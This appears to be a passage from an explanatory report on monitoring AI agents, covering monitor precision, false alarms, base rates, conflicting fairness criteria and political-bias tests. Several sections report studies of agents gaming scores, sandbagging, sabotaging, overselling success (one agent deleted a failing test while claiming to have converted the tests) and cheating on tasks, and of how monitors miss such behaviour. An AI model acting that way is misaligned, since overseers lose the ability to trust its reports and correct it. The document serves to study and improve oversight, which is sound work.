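A program that calculates an answer or reads it from a record does not rely on the model's memory. In *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026), models reconcile conflicting reports about, for example, a warehouse's dispatch status. The check reads the original record and enters its value without asking any model to agree. Dubey's program for recalculating totals worked similarly. Such a program still repeats any error in the record, such as the swapped labels in the fungicide trial.

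People's mistakes seem to overlap less than models' do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. But human labels don't make a panel of models independent. Kohli found that better ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve, even when the right answers were used to set the weights. For each of eight factuality datasets, Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labelled examples to choose a voting method, and they ended up with a plain majority vote every time.

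Labels are more useful for measuring the overlap. An operator can run both checkers on outputs with known errors and count the errors that both miss. If both miss 13 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate is about 7% to 21%. If each checker misses 20% of errors, this interval excludes the 4% joint rate expected from independent misses but includes the 20% expected if the second checker adds nothing. The count also leaves out errors that the labellers missed.

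## How many false alarms a monitor can afford

A second checker can catch errors the first one missed, but every checker also flags some sound work. How much this matters depends on the monitor's false-positive rate (the share of sound outputs it flags) and on how common real failures are.

Suppose a monitor reads a million agent outputs and flags 90% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones. If 1% of the outputs are faulty, it raises 9,000 correct flags and 49,500 false ones, so only about 15% of its flags are right. If 20% are faulty, the same monitor's precision is about 82%. In general,

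precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)),

where r is the recall, b is the base rate and f is the false-positive rate.

| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Hours to review every flag, at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 2% | 8,475 |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% | 9,750 |
| 20% | 180,000 | 40,000 | 82% | 36,667 |

If a backdoor occurs in one output in 1,000, reviewers have to read about 56 flags for each backdoor they find. Most flags for a common content error are correct, but there are far more of them. The 220,000 flags in the last row would take about 22 people a year to review.

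A monitor for rare failures can still be precise if its false-positive rate is low enough. Judging by the flags experts reviewed, the rule-based audit of references in science and engineering papers raised only about seven false alarms per million references. Language models that read whole traces raise many more. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as detectors of reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the intended task). At the same threshold, their false-positive rates ranged from 2.2% to 35.3%.

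### Base rates outside the laboratory

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely oversold their success in around 2% of them. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted a test that it couldn't get to work. With the 90% recall and 5% false-positive rate used above, a monitor would raise about 155 correct flags and 421 false ones across all 8,600 sessions, a precision of 27%.

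The 2% covers only severe cases of one kind of misreporting. Smaller inaccuracies are probably more common, and the research agents given impossible tasks had integrity problems in about a third of their runs.

The base rate also depends on the agent. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security startup Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and several other companies' models in 10% or more. The example monitor's precision would be 13% on the first model, 43% on the second and at least 67% on the others. If an operator switches to a more honest agent, a larger share of alarms will therefore be false, even though the monitor is no worse.

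### Auditors that read agent logs

The evaluation organisation METR (2025) built MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, to test how well monitors detect reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The best monitors caught 80–90% of the bad runs at a false-positive rate of 5%. METR concluded that such monitors can be useful if someone has time to check the false positives, but need significant improvement where an operator can accept very few.

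In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the logs. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a catch rate of about 98% for reward hacking and 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

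That ratio means a precision of 40%, which would change with the base rate. At 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, 40% precision implies misbehaviour in about 3% of logs. MALT doesn't provide a realistic base rate, because METR searched for bad runs and also instructed models to misbehave. Of the 2,690 human-reviewed transcripts, 62% contained a labelled behaviour. On that mix, a monitor with 85% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have a precision of 97%. If only 2% of runs were bad, the same monitor's precision would be 26%.

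Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are unsuitable for catching nearly every case but very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. If a monitor flags a share F of all outputs, an operator can correct for its known error rates:

b = (F − f) / (r − f).

The estimate is more reliable when failures are common. Suppose the operator believes the false-positive rate is 5% when it is really 5.5%. If the true base rate is 1%, the formula gives 1.6%. If the true base rate is 20%, it gives 20.5%.

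Sabotage may be harder to detect than reward hacking. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that human and AI auditors both missed many planted flaws and would not be accurate enough where sabotage is rarer.

### Fewer misses, more false alarms

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 samples of question answering, coding and reasoning, with one bad and one benign response for each of 1,505 tasks. The bad responses included insecure code, wrong answers prompted by a misleading hint, and attempts to exploit a flaw in the task's scoring.

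Monitors that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Changing a monitor's instructions also often lowered one rate and raised the other. The table compares two prompts on four models. The short prompt asked only whether there was misbehaviour, while the longer one asked the monitor to find any misbehaviour or related feature that could reduce safety or reliability, and to quote evidence for it.

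| Monitor | Missed, short prompt | False alarms, short prompt | Missed, longer prompt | False alarms, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

Three of the four raised more false alarms with the longer prompt, although its instructions were to be conservative and not to speculate. Yang and colleagues suggest that requiring evidence encourages over-interpretation. The broader question may also contribute, since almost any response has some feature that could reduce reliability.

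These models are old, and some of their false alarms may be justified. For harmful requests, the benign response was the one people preferred out of two, and it could still have been poor. But even half the false-alarm rate would be too high for many uses. At a base rate of 20%, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the short prompt would have a precision of 37%, and halving its false alarms would raise this only to 54%.

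Yang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, as a monitor. Training on examples of unsafe code cut its miss rate on such code from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms. But this monitor missed 86% of the coding responses that exploited a scoring flaw. Training on answers swayed by hints produced a monitor that missed little in almost every category but flagged 64–93% of benign responses.

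Long agent runs make detection harder. In Quan and colleagues' tests, the four strongest detectors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two collections of tool-using runs than on other material. The share of reward hacking they caught fell by about 25 to 28 points. The collections also differed in their tasks and in how people labelled them, so tool use may not be the only cause.

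### Honest mistakes

Nearly all these results concern misbehaviour, not bias or factual error. The arithmetic applies to any failure, but the measured rates may not, partly because flagging an honest mistake counts as a false alarm in a misbehaviour test, even if a scientist would want to know about the mistake.

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, measured how often a monitor raises false alarms. A small agent had to match orders with delivery records, and it could raise its visible score by dropping orders from the task or marking unfinished ones complete. With one prompt, an 8-billion-parameter monitor caught 13 of the 14 runs in which the agent tried this, but it also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures and 4 of 9 honest successes. With a second prompt, it raised no false alarms but caught only 4 of the 14. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught 9 with the second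 prompt and flagged one honest failure.

The first set-up detected cheating with a precision of 13/37, or 35%. If the aim had been to find any failed run, counting the 14 cheating runs as failures, its precision would have been 33/37, or 89%. That is only slightly better than the 84% that flagging every run would have given.

A monitor can also flag the right run for the wrong reason. Kezendirane used scripted agents that raised their scores by adding easy orders that weren't part of the task, a trick that no prompt mentioned. The small monitor flagged all 25 of these runs and none of 25 similar honest ones, but its explanations described things that hadn't happened, such as required orders being removed. A reviewer who checked the explanation might dismiss a correct flag. Gemini usually described the trick accurately but never flagged it.

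The results on hints in *AutoMonitor-Bench* come closest to measuring how well monitors detect factual error. Yang and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly without a hint and incorrectly with one, so every bad response ended in a wrong answer. With the short prompt, the four monitors in the table missed 24–49% of these wrong answers and flagged 14–25% of the correct responses. Most of the questions were mathematical, scientific or moral multiple-choice problems with an answer key, which makes them easier to check than new research. The category is named "Sycophancy & Bias", but it covers bias towards a hint, not bias about groups of people.

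### Flags on single biased decisions

Even clear evidence that an agent favours one group over another is a poor guide to which individual decisions were biased. In the hospital example, the agent advanced 620 of 1,000 applications under one name and 550 under the other. If the less favoured name never helped an applicant, it caused 70 of the 450 rejections under that name. A monitor that flagged all 450 would have a precision of 16%.

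Rerunning each application with the other name would narrow the search, but some decisions change at random. In Arcuschin and colleagues' test of religion, about 224 loan decisions changed in favour of the minority applicant and 131 changed the other way. If the 131 reflect only randomness, a similar number of the 224 probably do too, so religion would explain at most about 42% of the 224. The operator can be confident that the agent is biased without knowing which applicants the bias affected. Correcting the agent and deciding all the cases again makes more sense than reviewing the flagged ones.

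### Filtering the flags

An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring a second monitor to confirm each flag. In the example with a 1% base rate, a second monitor with the same error rates and independent mistakes would leave 8,100 correct flags and 2,475 false ones, a precision of 77%. If the two monitors' decisions had a correlation of 0.4 on both faulty and sound outputs, confirmation would leave about 8,460 correct flags and 21,285 false ones, a precision of 28%.

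*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a system that first applies rules that need little compute to decide when a language model should audit an agent's actions. Without these rules, the auditor detected 81.5% of unsafe runs and flagged 11.8% of safe ones. After a model tuned the rules and the audit prompt together, the system detected 72.8% and falsely flagged 5.9%, using about 70% fewer tokens. With untuned rules, it did worse than with none, detecting 37.0% and falsely flagging 13.2%. If 1% of runs were unsafe, only 11% of the runs flagged by the tuned system would be unsafe.

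### Choosing what to do with a flag

How much precision an operator needs depends on what happens after a flag. If acting on a real error saves b and acting on a false alarm loses c, acting is worthwhile when

precision > c / (b + c).

Suppose a false claim that reaches readers creates four hours of work for the agricultural institute, and checking a flag takes ten minutes. The other figures below are also invented, and the savings are net of checking time.

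| Response | Saved on a real error | Lost on a false alarm | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the report and redo the analysis | 240 minutes | 240 minutes | 50% |
| Abstain by leaving out the claim | 240 minutes | 60 minutes | 20% |
| Label the claim as unverified, which half of readers heed | 120 minutes | 10 minutes | 8% |
| Have a person review the claim before release | 230 minutes | 10 minutes | 4% |
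| Release the report, then review and correct it | 50 minutes | 10 minutes | 17% |

At the 15% precision that results from a 1% base rate, labelling and early review are worthwhile, but blocking is not. At 82%, all five actions are worthwhile. More serious errors lower the precision needed. If letting a malicious code change through would waste 400 hours and blocking a sound one would waste four, blocking is worthwhile at any precision above 1%, so GitHub's practice of blocking on a single "true" can be reasonable even if most of its flags are wrong.

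The calculation leaves out practical differences between abstaining, labelling and correcting late. A monitor that abstains should do better than withholding the same number of answers at random, and Gurram's monitor did not. Readers may stop noticing a label that appears on a fifth of all claims. Late correction works for a web page that the institute can edit, but it may reach a rejected job applicant after they have accepted another post.

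### What reviewers can handle

If there are too many flags to review, an operator can check a random sample of them. Among 1,000 flags from the example with a 1% base rate, reviewers would find about 154 errors, compared with 10 in 1,000 outputs chosen at random. At a base rate of 20%, the numbers are 818 and 200. Reviewing flags instead of random outputs therefore helps more when errors are rare, multiplying the errors found by about 15 rather than 4, even though the monitor's precision is much lower. Reviewers also need to see some unflagged outputs to learn what the monitor misses.

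Random audits can deter deliberate misconduct as well as detect it. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) shows in an economic model that even rare audits can deter misconduct if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance which runs will be checked. Audits don't deter honest mistakes, such as misreading a table, because the agent doesn't choose to make them, but they still help by finding those mistakes so they can be corrected.

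The studies of AI auditors count false alarms but don't measure how people respond to them. Yang and colleagues warn that false alarms can overwhelm human oversight. This is plausible, since hospital staff are known to respond less to equipment alarms that are often false. At a precision of 15%, a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 85% of the time. If tired reviewers wrongly dismissed 30% of the correct flags, the share of errors caught would fall from 90% to 63%.

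Using another model for the review saves people's time, but it can be expensive, and the model also makes mistakes. Hall and Thompson describe a METR investigation of about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in which the team spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis. METR warned that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. An operator can test either kind of reviewer, human or model, by mixing outputs with known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewer dismisses.

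## Who decides what counts as biased or inaccurate

A monitor's precision is meaningful only after someone has decided which outputs are faulty. This is easy for the agricultural institute's misreported 94.1%, because the correct figure is on file, but much harder for a loan decision, a summary of a political dispute or a claim that divides scientists. People who agree on every fact about such an output can still disagree about whether a monitor should flag it.

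### Fairness criteria that conflict

Suppose a bank's agent labels some loan applicants as likely to default, and the bank could find out whether each applicant would have defaulted. The bank compares two groups of 1,000 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Defaulters with a high-risk label | 400 | 160 |
| Repayers with a high-risk label | 100 | 40 |
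| Share of high-risk labels that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of repayers with a high-risk label | 20% | 5% |

The bank's manager could call the label fair because applicants who get it have an 80% chance of default in either group. But an applicant from group A who would have repaid could object that she was four times as likely to get the label as someone in group B who would also have repaid.

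Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this conflict is a matter of arithmetic. Within any group,

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

The false-positive rate (FPR) is here the share of repayers who get the label, and the true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of defaulters who get it. The positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of labels that are right. The base rate p is the share of the group that would default. The formula follows from counting labels. The agent correctly labels a fraction p × TPR of the group, and each correct label comes with (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the wrong labels as a fraction of the group, and dividing that by the share of repayers, 1 − p, gives the FPR.

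With PPV and TPR both at 0.8, the last two factors multiply to 0.2. Group A's base rate of 50% makes the first factor 1, so its false-positive rate is 20%. Group B's base rate of 20% makes the first factor 0.25, so its false-positive rate is 5%. The bank could lower group A's false-positive rate to 5% and keep 80% of its high-risk labels correct, but the agent would miss 400 of that group's 500 defaulters. Or the bank could raise group B's false-positive rate to 20%, but only half of that group's high-risk labels would be correct. When base rates differ, only a perfect predictor, which has no false positives, avoids this tradeoff.

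The formula explained a public dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the label was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants and found support for both claims. Because 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, equally reliable labels had to produce unequal error rates.

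Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for risk scores at about the same time. If a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group, the groups generally can't also have the same average score both among people who reoffend and among people who don't.

Which inequality matters more depends partly on what the label does to people. Chouldechova shows that when a label brings a penalty, unequal false-positive rates become unequal penalties for people who did nothing wrong. If the bank charges labelled applicants an extra €500, repayers in group A pay €75 more on average than repayers in group B. But *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that the false-positive rate is a poor guide to how well a group fares. A court can sometimes lower one group's rate by predicting less accurately for that group, and it would then detain lower-risk people instead of those who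 posed the greatest risk.

The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that checks claims. Suppose half of an agent's answers in Hindi contain an error, compared with a fifth of its answers in English. A monitor with 80% precision and 80% recall in both languages would wrongly flag 20% of the correct Hindi answers and 5% of the correct English ones. The operator has to decide whether this difference is a defect in the monitor.

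### Two companies' measures of political bias

A political answer can't be checked for balance against a later outcome, the way a credit score can be checked against loan defaults. Companies that want to measure political bias in their models therefore have to define balance themselves.

The method in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) grades one answer at a time. The test has about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

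- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged questions produced the most bias, and charged liberal questions had more effect than charged conservative ones. Even the answers OpenAI had prepared as examples of objectivity scored above zero. The company estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, up to 1% of those could be biased.

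Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives a model matching requests from opposing political perspectives, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the model engaged with both equally well. Comparing the two answers can reveal unequal treatment that neither would show by itself, such as three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and it separately measures refusals and whether answers acknowledge opposing views.

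In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic gave its own models a system prompt asking for balance, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any system prompt. It acknowledges that such prompts can make an appreciable difference.

Anthropic also tried other graders, including GPT-5, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the even-handedness verdicts. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on only 85%. The models' agreement could still reflect shared mistakes, and they did not always apply the same standard of even-handedness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

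The two methods have different weaknesses. OpenAI's grader can flag an opinion in a single answer, but it depends on some prior standard for what full coverage of a topic looks like. Anthropic's method depends less on a prior standard because each answer serves as the standard for the other. But the two requests must be comparable, which depends on whoever chose the pairs. Anthropic's method can also rate a model as even-handed when it treats both sides equally badly.

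Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have settled what bias is, and Anthropic states that no agreed definition exists. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines the word and that the five faults it lists mostly concern how ChatGPT behaves towards users, though OpenAI calls these faults an operational definition.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives newer scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and mentions a broader review with three outside organisations. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, refers to the 2025 evaluation but gives no new results.

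### Tests by outsiders

Campbell Brown, the head of Forum AI, told The Straits Times that AI companies are "essentially grading their own homework". In her company's AI-graded test, the chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right.

Self-assessment may itself be biased. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tend to discuss their own makers' controversies more favourably than other companies'. It also points to a tension in Anthropic's published principles for Claude, under which the model should be politically even-handed but also avoid damaging Anthropic's reputation.

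A test from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, produced far lower scores than the companies' own tests. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) paired subjects such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan, and asked models to argue for and against each. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam in the same way, offering a critique of particular doctrines and practices instead.

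GPT-5.5 also graded the answers on two measures. Sentiment consistency falls when a model applies rhetorical techniques, such as selective caveats or loaded wording, to only one side. Helpfulness consistency falls when answers hedge or refuse. A model that is vague about everything scores well on the first measure but badly on the second. Phan and colleagues also ran Anthropic's test, which allows a comparison.

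| Model | Anthropic's test | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, since the sentiment score averages three grades from "no bias" to "frequent bias". Still, an operator checking whether GPT-5.5 is politically balanced would be reassured by one test and worried by the other. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's own instructions on even-handedness, sentiment consistency rose and helpfulness consistency fell by about as much.

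Phan and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, to be more consistent. Its sentiment score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score on Anthropic's test from 82% to 98%. The training rewarded answers halfway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, both written by another model. The researchers acknowledge that any slant in the examples affects what the model learns as balance, and that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus. They suggest that developers could instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly chosen people who deliberate before recommending a policy.

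Other researchers have looked for standards outside the models. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares models' votes on motions with those of real parties. This shows which parties a model resembles, but not which party, if any, it should resemble. Another possible standard is what users perceive. Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly see a left-leaning slant in some popular models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. In *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (Axios, 2025), OpenAI's researchers said the public probably perceives more bias than they had measured. Users could be mistaken, or the test could miss what bothers them.

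Results also depend on the details of the test. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Chatterjee (2026) gave a political questionnaire to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all shifted the results considerably. Both companies concentrated on American politics, which leaves out other kinds of partiality. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test on international conflicts, two Qwen3.5 models rejected a scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs. The other models did so in at most 2.8%.

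### Accuracy as journalists judge it

Journalists have long-standing standards for accuracy that include more than getting facts right. For *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave about the news. DW, one of the broadcasters, lists the criteria as accuracy, sourcing, context, appropriate editorialising, and the separation of fact from opinion.

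The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, including serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. A quarter of all answers therefore had a significant problem without a major inaccuracy, and a monitor that only checked facts would have passed them. Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, while Search Engine Journal reports 37% or lower for the other products.

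Sourcing scores can be misleading because some publishers restrict automated access. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), which audited six chatbots, points out that companies that respect these limits will cite the BBC less, however good their search is. The broadcasters also have a stake in the outcome, since AI assistants compete with them for audiences.

Sims's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* reports that the share of answers with serious errors fell from 51% in the BBC's first study, in February 2025, to 37%. The EBU said it hoped to repeat the research regularly, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows it still citing the October 2025 figures in July, so a newer round had probably not appeared by then.

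### Right facts in a misleading frame

*Norway’s deadliest terrorist attack, through the eyes of AI chatbots* (Vatndal, Setty and colleagues, 2026), an audit from Norway, examined answers that get the facts right and still mislead. It used 208 prompts, half in English and half in Norwegian, about the far-right attacks of 22 July 2011, which killed 77 people. Some prompts were neutral questions, while others contained false premises or tried to draw the model into role-play. Nine chatbots passed between 64% and 96% of the time.

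The models mostly stated the basic facts correctly and rejected conspiracy theories. But several then brought the same ideas back in softer language, for instance by crediting the "legitimate concerns" behind them. Vatndal and colleagues call this "reject-then-launder". A fact-checking program would find a correct rejection and perhaps no false sentence after it.

The judgement is less objective than a check of dates or names. Two models, Grok and one from OpenAI, graded every response against a criterion specific to the prompt, and their results differed by up to 17 percentage points, more than half the gap between the best and worst chatbots. Vatndal and colleagues also work with companies that sell fact-checking and extremism monitoring. A historian may have good reason to explain what grievances a movement exploited, so a monitor that flagged every such explanation would suppress sound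 work along with the laundering.

*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) groups this audit with work by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and NewsGuard, but they measured different failures. The institute found that almost a fifth of chatbots' responses on the war in Ukraine cited Russian state-attributed sources. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. Neither figure measures how often chatbots mislead with true statements.

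The choice of standard also matters in more favourable results. When NPR compared chatbots with search engines, it counted an answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge a false story at all. An answer that rejected a conspiracy theory and then excused it would have passed. Full Fact noticed a related problem in a Gemini model's answer to a question about whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over his priorities. The model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but then falsely claimed that the King had intervened in the city's affairs. A monitor therefore has to check the whole answer, including claims that go beyond the question.

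### Where experts disagree

Research agents often work on unsettled questions. Suppose the agricultural institute asks whether a fungicide harms bees, and the field studies conflict. Anthropic wants Claude to represent multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate views exist. To apply either policy, someone has to decide whether the bee question meets its condition.

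A report can mislead readers by making a question look more open or more settled than it is. If 95 of 100 equally good studies find no harm, a report that gives both sides equal space makes the question look open, although a test that rewards equal depth might score it well. A report that gives only the majority view makes the question look settled, even if the studies split 55 to 45. "True" and "false" are poor labels for such claims, so a better monitor would compare how firmly the report states its conclusion with how much the evidence agrees, and flag a mismatch. It would need a dated record of the main positions and the evidence for each, with the names of the people who compiled it, so that others could challenge their choices.

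Accuracy and political balance can also conflict. Phan and colleagues cite a finding by Fulay and colleagues that training models to be truthful made them lean left. The training data may have been slanted, or the facts on some disputed questions may favour one side. Measuring the lean can't show which explanation is right, and a monitor that corrected it automatically could make a model less accurate.

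Most claims that contradict a well-tested finding are wrong, which is a good reason to defer to consensus. But research agents exist partly to produce findings that change the consensus. Suppose nine out of ten reports that contradict an accepted view are mistaken, so a monitor that flags them all has a precision of 90%. If blocking an error saves four hours of work and blocking a discovery loses 400, blocking is worthwhile only above a precision of 400/404, or about 99%. It makes more sense to send the flagged reports to a specialist, who can check whether the agent acknowledged the conflict with earlier work and whether its evidence is strong enough to justify the claim.

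### What the law requires

The US federal government requires the language models it buys to be neutral. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets out two "unbiased AI principles". "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan and bars developers from building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into contracts and to update their purchasing procedures by 11 March 2026.

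The order covers only what the government buys, but it affects how companies present their products. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's publication on even-handedness came as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". Supporters of the order can argue that any buyer may specify what it wants, and that a public agency shouldn't use a tool with a hidden slant. Critics can reply that the order is not neutral either, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma.

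The European Union's AI Act regulates particular uses of AI instead of viewpoints. It classes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers must check training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and try to prevent them. Developers must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions for use. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

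The Act sets no general accuracy threshold and doesn't choose between measures of fairness. It would require the bank to look for bias but leave the bank to decide, within the limits of existing discrimination law, whether to aim for equally reliable labels or equal error rates. The agricultural institute's research agent probably isn't a high-risk system, so the Act's accuracy duty wouldn't require anyone to check its 94.1% figure.
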